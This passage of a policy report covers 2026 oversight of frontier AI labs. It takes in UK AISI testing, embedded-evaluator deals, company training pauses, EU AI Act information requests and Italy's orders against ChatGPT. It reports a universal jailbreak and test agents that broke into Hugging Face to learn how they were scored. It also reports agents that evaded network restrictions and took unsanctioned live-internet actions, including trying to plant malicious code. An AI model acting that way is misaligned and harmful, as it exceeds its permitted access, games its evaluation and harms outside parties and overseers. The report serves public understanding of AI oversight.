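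The third case, in the spring of 2026, ended less well. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Finding it took experts six hours. OpenAI says in its system card, the safety document published with the model, that it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check. Other outside testers had found that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak confirmed in their own campaigns. This is some reassurance, though they may not have tried the same attack.

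Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. He accepts that the model may have been safe, but objects that a company with no duty to listen to its testers made the decision alone. A supervisor with power over releases could have insisted on a working copy and a few more days.

Most information about these cases comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. Still, the companies describe specific faults and repairs, and OpenAI admitted the failed check on GPT-5.5 in its own document.

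The cases also fit the calculation that applies to banks. UK AISI cannot issue an order, so a developer has reason to act only on findings that it would want to fix anyway. Jailbreaks fit that description because they embarrass the company and often take fairly little work to fix. Similarly, in 2025 the American testers at CAISI found a way to take over a ChatGPT Agent user's computer session, with a success rate of about 50 percent, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. No developer in these cases said that it had postponed a release because of the findings.

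### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

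METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic then searched its own records and found the intrusions by Claude models that it disclosed on 30 July.

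UK AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a simulated hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

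These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left. UK AISI also says it cannot tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

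The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had already gone on for several days. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. A body that tests dangerous capabilities can cause some of the harm it is trying to prevent, so developers may reasonably ask about its security before they give it an unprotected model.

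On 28 September UK AISI published another finding, this time from simulations. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported reason was OpenAI's own internal testing, and UK AISI had tested a different model, so the timing alone does not show that its finding influenced the decision.

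### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and promised to admit embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit them. The evaluators would get about the same access as employees and be allowed to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

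On 29 September President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

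The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding". He has also praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The companies choose their own assessors, which a bank cannot do.

Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, illustrated the problem. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic said it would pay Faculty directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic said at the time that it was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

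### What the companies had carried out by December

The two companies first had to agree terms with the evaluators, which was difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak, or that an evaluator would take what it had learned to a competitor. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

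The fear of leaks is reasonable, but information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. Whoever decides what to redact therefore has considerable influence over the findings.

By mid-October Anthropic had brought in six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published by NDTV. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

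OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms, and the main arrangements at both companies compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
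| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
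| Transluce, at OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic had thus largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started something useful but smaller. OpenAI's evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. But he points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a weaker standard, and it may well be right.

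Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would be a serious loss, because talking to staff is one of the main advantages evaluators get from working inside a company.

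Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will struggle just to read everything. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, but the Federal Reserve's dedicated teams have been much larger, and they can escalate. John Strand, owner of another security firm, considers the access rare and hopes it becomes standard. Both can be right, because six good researchers may find problems that nobody outside could have found and still be unable to say that the rest of the company is in order.

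### The pauses that companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI announced the first of its pauses on 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident. It had stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It applied only to training aimed at deployment, but OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

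The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would suspend "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a finished model) for its most capable models, while less capable ones could continue. It gave no date for resuming, saying it first had to be confident in additional safeguards.

News agencies gave different reasons for this decision. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), cited OpenAI's report of an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

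The third decision was OpenAI's. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). KTVU adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns. GPT-6 Astra, which was already available to customers, was not affected.

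Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of developing its next frontier model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. He wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and make the model behave more reliably. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

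Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the internal use of one, but it continued to release other products, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied by then, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

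Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, although continuing research would reduce the loss.

### Did outside pressure cause the pauses?

Incidents and test results explain OpenAI's decisions best. The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, the September pause followed further misbehaviour by agents, and the release was shelved after poor results in internal tests. No official is known to have asked for any of the three. If anything, the federal government was discouraging such steps, since Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down.

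OpenAI was still under pressure. Hugging Face had discovered the July attack and made it public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have dealt with it quietly. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI laboratories. State attorneys general had more specific leverage because, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), they had obtained commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision when it restructured. OpenAI's managers may have had these commitments in mind, but that would be hard to show from the timing alone.

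Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because no single event came just before it. The company had disclosed its own intrusions in July, and its chief executive had spent the autumn telling others to slow down, so continuing at full speed would have looked hypocritical. The simplest explanation is that managers believed what they were saying and applied a stricter internal standard.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to postpone the launches. It had raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so it could afford to wait, and a stolen model or a public disaster would have been expensive. But Amodei called the postponements "costly delays", as CNN reported through Scripps News, and a newly listed company usually wants to show investors growth.

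The pause also supported Anthropic's political campaign. Amodei announced the pause in an essay that asked Congress to regulate the whole industry, and Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' pauses when they called for stricter rules. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. But because the delay reduces Anthropic's lead, it is unlikely to give the company an advantage unless a law follows quickly and applies to its competitors too.

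So the pauses are weak evidence that outsiders can steer a developer by asking, and better evidence that a company will stop when its own staff find something alarming. Outside testers and victims can help cause that alarm and make it harder to ignore.

### The case for voluntary influence, and its limits

Speed is the clearest advantage. OpenAI took one business day to repair the fault that CAISI found, whereas the Federal Reserve never finished its draft agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. The comparison favours the AI testers, since a software fault is much easier to correct than a bank's management. But UK AISI and the developers also avoided arguments about legal authority, and the testers could try a new attack the following week.

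Voluntary testing can also give testers deeper access than a law written in general terms. A legislature probably wouldn't have thought to ask for the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The company's engineers offered it because it helped the testers find faults the engineers wanted to fix. Officials could use a binding information request to obtain the same material only if they knew it existed.

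Supporters also expect a company to show its weaknesses more readily to a partner than to someone who may punish it. Events in 2026 only partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal about their own failures. Google, however, did not disclose until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and it did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Voluntary testing did not reveal the intrusions during those four months, but a legal duty to report them might have.

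A developer can also end its cooperation, or continue it but give testers less time and fewer tools. Doing so openly would attract criticism, and the company would lose expert advice that it gets from few other places. These reasons to cooperate are weakest when a company expects a damaging result just before an important launch, which is when the public most needs the test. Testers also know they could lose access to the next model, and may soften a finding to keep it.

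Companies can rewrite their pledges too. Anthropic had promised for years to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But competition also tempts companies to neglect safety, so the promise no longer applies in the situation where it would have mattered most.

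Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run, although its policy did not require it to. That is a point in favour of voluntary action, but Amodei wrote that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance. In January, Anthropic's managers will decide whether they have made enough progress on safety to start training. METR's six evaluators will be able to criticise the decision but not stop it.

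## The EU AI Office: from dialogue to binding requests

The EU AI Office can legally demand much of what UK AISI can only request. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which since 2 August 2026 has had the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission's powers range from demanding documents to taking a model off the European market, but the only one it is known to have used in the first four months is the information request.

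All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

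### The powers in the legal text

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | To check whether a provider is obeying the Act, or when its scientific panel gives good reasons for asking |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through a software interface or to the source code | When the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
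| 93 | Tell a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a provider | When the provider, on purpose or through negligence, breaks the Act, misleads officials, or refuses information, access or a measure |

The Act uses the word "request" for the first three powers, even the power to have a model withdrawn. But the Commission can fine a company that refuses, so a request to withdraw a model is effectively an order.

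Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, an information request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before the Commission evaluates a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Article 93 does not set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so on paper these harsher measures have fewer preconditions. In practice, a court would expect the Commission to show that a withdrawal was proportionate, which would be difficult if nobody had tested the model.

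Under Article 94, providers have the same procedural rights as companies that face action under the EU's general rules on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply before adopting it. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

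A fine of three percent of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a company that doubles its sales every year it equals only five or six days of current revenue. Some developers might be willing to pay that to keep an important model on sale, and the threat of losing the European market is probably more persuasive than the fine.

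### Dialogue first, with the option of a binding promise

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission demands information, seeks access to a model or requires a measure. Officials might use the dialogue to ask how a company tests a model internally and which safeguards it relies on, and the answers may make an evaluation unnecessary. Under the Act, the AI Office decides whether to open a dialogue, so a company cannot insist on one to gain time.

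Less formal talks, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, began in August 2025. The Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. The talks had limited success with some companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an official speaking in March 2026, larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so companies risked little by waiting.

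The Commission can also end a structured dialogue by making a provider's offer legally binding, and may then declare that it sees no further grounds for action. For example, a developer might offer to run its hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet. Its managers could drop a voluntary promise when a test became urgent, but once the Commission has issued a decision, dropping the measure would break a legal obligation.

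The company benefits because the case ends without a finding that it broke the law. The Commission gets a specific obligation without having to prove a breach. The result is stronger than a bank's memorandum of understanding. But the text adopted in 2024 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to treat it as a failure to carry out a required measure. Settling this way also means no court decides what the Act requires, so other developers learn less from the case.

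### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice translates them into more specific steps. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, send the AI Office a report on each such model, and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

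Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing is voluntary, and breaking the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. Signatories benefit mainly because they may rely on the Code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, so they know in advance what officials will look for. The Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office promised to work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that had signed.

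A company that refuses to sign the Code has to demonstrate its compliance in another adequate way. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that the company may receive more demands for information and access, since officials will know less about how it works. The company is not fined for refusing, but it needs more of its lawyers' and engineers' time and cannot be sure that its alternative will satisfy the Commission. The Code is still an indirect intervention because the company can decline, although declining changes how its supervisor treats it, somewhat as a poor rating does for a bank.

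Much of the Code depends on companies assessing themselves. A developer decides what level of risk is acceptable for its models and then reports whether it has stayed below that level. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and two other campaign groups objected to this reliance on self-declaration. They want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, for example about computing power and test results.

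### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. It described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

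One of the two sets of letters concerned safety and security, including how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

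The other set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to the more than 30 companies, none of which had published the required summary or joined the informal dialogues. Borak gives the same figure for the safety and transparency requests combined. The Commission has not published a list that would settle this, but Mondaq's version seems more likely because few companies build the most advanced models, while dozens could have failed to publish a summary.

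Virkkunen's statements about the safety requests are not entirely consistent. In early September she said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had recently held close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In November she said they had gone to all the main AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic received information requests, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October. The Commission may have written to these two later than to the others, or Virkkunen may have been imprecise on one occasion.

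#### Did the companies have to answer?

Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase has a precise meaning in EU competition law, where a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined if it replies and misleads the Commission. It must answer if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for certain AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

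For the models themselves, Article 91 makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. The legal text therefore suggests that companies had to answer, whatever the letter was called. A company that didn't answer could be fined unless a court gave more weight to the letter's title than to the law.

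If the company lost, the fine could reach the full €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The Act also sets a lower limit of €7.5 million or 1 percent, but according to Mondaq it covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. Staying silent could also lead the AI Office to evaluate the company's model, which it may do when it lacks the information to judge compliance.

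Virkkunen said in November that all the companies that received the safety questions had replied and that the Commission was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, by the end of July, the Commission was in talks with both companies about attacks their agents had carried out during tests, including one on Hugging Face. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and followed up with information requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but had not independently verified.

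Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of the two companies, though the Commission has not announced a formal investigation of either. On the day the article appeared, Virkkunen said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The August letters covered the same topics, so Euronews had probably found out who received them and why.

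On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen revealed the new questions to Portuguese journalists three days later, but the journalists did not report whether the questions had the same legal basis as the first requests.

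Virkkunen also said the Commission needed them because the incident reports both companies had filed did not give it an overall picture, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Officials had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

A company cannot report facts it has not noticed, even in response to a binding request, but a demand for a full count could push a developer to search its old test records, as Anthropic did in July. The AI Office has also opened a channel for employees to report violations confidentially, so it does not depend entirely on what managers choose to tell it.

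Virkkunen has also tried to influence developers through the press. In remarks reported by AWP, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She suspected that some of these warnings were marketing, but she saw a clear danger that competition would lead companies to release products without enough testing.

### Does the Act reach models that are still in testing?

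Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

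This is a sensible place to draw the line, since an outside company suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale. But the line is harder to find in the text of the Act. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to collect data. An agent that breaks out of a test meant to be closed does not fit that definition well.

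The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If a company has a model on the market, the Commission can argue that poor control over that model's development and testing is a breach. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by treating everything from the main training run onwards as part of the life of a single model.

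A developer could reply that the duty starts only when that particular model goes on sale. On this view, the Act would not cover an incident with a model the company never released, but it would cover a test of a model customers were already using. This argument is weaker for companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, because they promised to assess risks before release too.

The timing of the incidents creates another problem. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not use the new power to punish earlier conduct. The November questions let officials collect the facts before taking a position on either dispute. A company could refuse to answer, arguing that the Act does not apply, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done so.

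### Too slow, or careful enough to survive in court?

No evaluation, order or fine involving a provider of a general-purpose model appears in accounts published up to early December. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. The Commission took the same approach on 2 December, when the AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps took effect. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it sent information requests to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

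The campaign groups behind the open letter want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They have some reason to be impatient. The Commission sent its detailed questions about the incidents 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By then, OpenAI had paused and restarted training, launched GPT-6 Astra and shelved the release of the next version. The Commission had no visible part in any of these decisions.

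Part of the delay was unavoidable, since the Commission had no formal powers until August. It then took only about three weeks to send its first requests. The Commission is also short of specialists. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The best argument for patience is that the Commission will have to defend any serious measure in court. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's competition fine of almost €1 billion on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded its meetings with other companies. A developer facing removal from the European market would almost certainly sue, and the dispute over testing would give it a serious case. If the Commission lost, other developers would take its next request less seriously.

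This argument justifies taking time over a fine or a withdrawal, but it does not explain why the Commission waited until November to ask how many incidents there had been. The Commission needed no earlier evidence to ask that, and the answer would have been a natural start to a record. The Act also lets officials move faster than they did. They can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first finding a company's answers insufficient, and in an emergency they can restrict a model before hearing the provider's case. Italy's data-protection authority, acting under a different law, blocked ChatGPT in 2023 before it had finished investigating. Delay also weakens the threat of enforcement behind the questions, because developers may expect to replace a model before any order arrives.

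A faster order might not have helped in this case. The attacks came from tests inside the companies, and taking a model off the European market would not stop a developer from testing it in California. A requirement to isolate the test computers properly would address the problem more directly. The Commission could get such a requirement in place quickly if OpenAI or Anthropic offered it as a commitment. Otherwise it would first have to evaluate a model and show a serious systemic risk, and the developer could challenge the decision by arguing that the Act does not cover testing.

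## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has twice issued an order before investigating. On 30 March 2023 it told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with several of the changes the Garante wanted. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek but obtained much less.

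Italy's data protection authority acted against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which is older than the AI Act. The GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of people's data. An authority can use this against a chatbot without any special power over chatbots, because a chatbot cannot serve people without processing their account data and what they type.

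### The urgent order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, as it recounts in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

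The Garante objected to more than the leak. It believed that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data and had no adequate legal basis for doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency procedure. Il Foglio (2023) explained that such an order lapses unless the full four-member panel confirms it within a month. The panel did so on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

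Critics questioned the haste. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, pointed out that the order did not explain why it could not wait for the panel to meet. This was a fair objection, since ChatGPT had been available for four months. The leak was recent, but none of the measures the Garante later demanded concerned protection against leaks.

### The conditions for coming back

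OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to propose a meeting, and its top managers spoke to the panel by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The panel answered on 11 April with nine requirements, which appear in full in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The main ones were:

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
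|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a notice explaining how it trains its models on personal data, including data about people who do not use ChatGPT |
| 30 April | Offer online tools for objecting to this use of one's data, and for having false information corrected or, where that is technically impossible, erased |
| 30 April | Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" |
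| 30 April | Ask all users in Italy for their age and keep out those who say they are minors |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for proper age checks, to begin by 30 September |

The Garante promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the requirements due by 30 April, but reserved the right to intervene again if the company met them poorly. Announcing the deadline in a press release, *ChatGPT* (Garante privacy, 2023), would have made it awkward for officials to add demands later.

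OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy and existing opt-out form easier to find, and to give people in the EU a new form for refusing the use of their data in training.

The changes were real but small for an AI developer. OpenAI did not have to retrain a model or delete a training set, and the age check relied on users telling the truth. Most of the work was for lawyers and web designers, and an official could check much of it by visiting the website.

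Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made the changes because a regulator forced it to. The timing supports this. The article also says that OpenAI would not have established a European presence without wider pressure from European authorities. That claim is more doubtful, because OpenAI told an Italian court that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

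The requirements due after ChatGPT's return appear to have worked less well. The Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to carry out the information campaign, though no court has ruled on the accusation. The difficulty of the task may be part of the reason, since a national media campaign takes more work than a web form. But OpenAI also had less to gain from running the campaign, because it had already regained its Italian users when the campaign was due. A supervisor who cares about a particular requirement would do better to lift the restriction only after the developer has met it.

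### A fine that did not survive

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, and in November it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, not properly informed people and not verified users' ages.

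OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company argued the fine was far larger than its Italian revenue at the time. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, nearly three years after the leak, the court annulled the whole decision.

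In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten reasons for annulling the decision, that the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI broke the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data-protection authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

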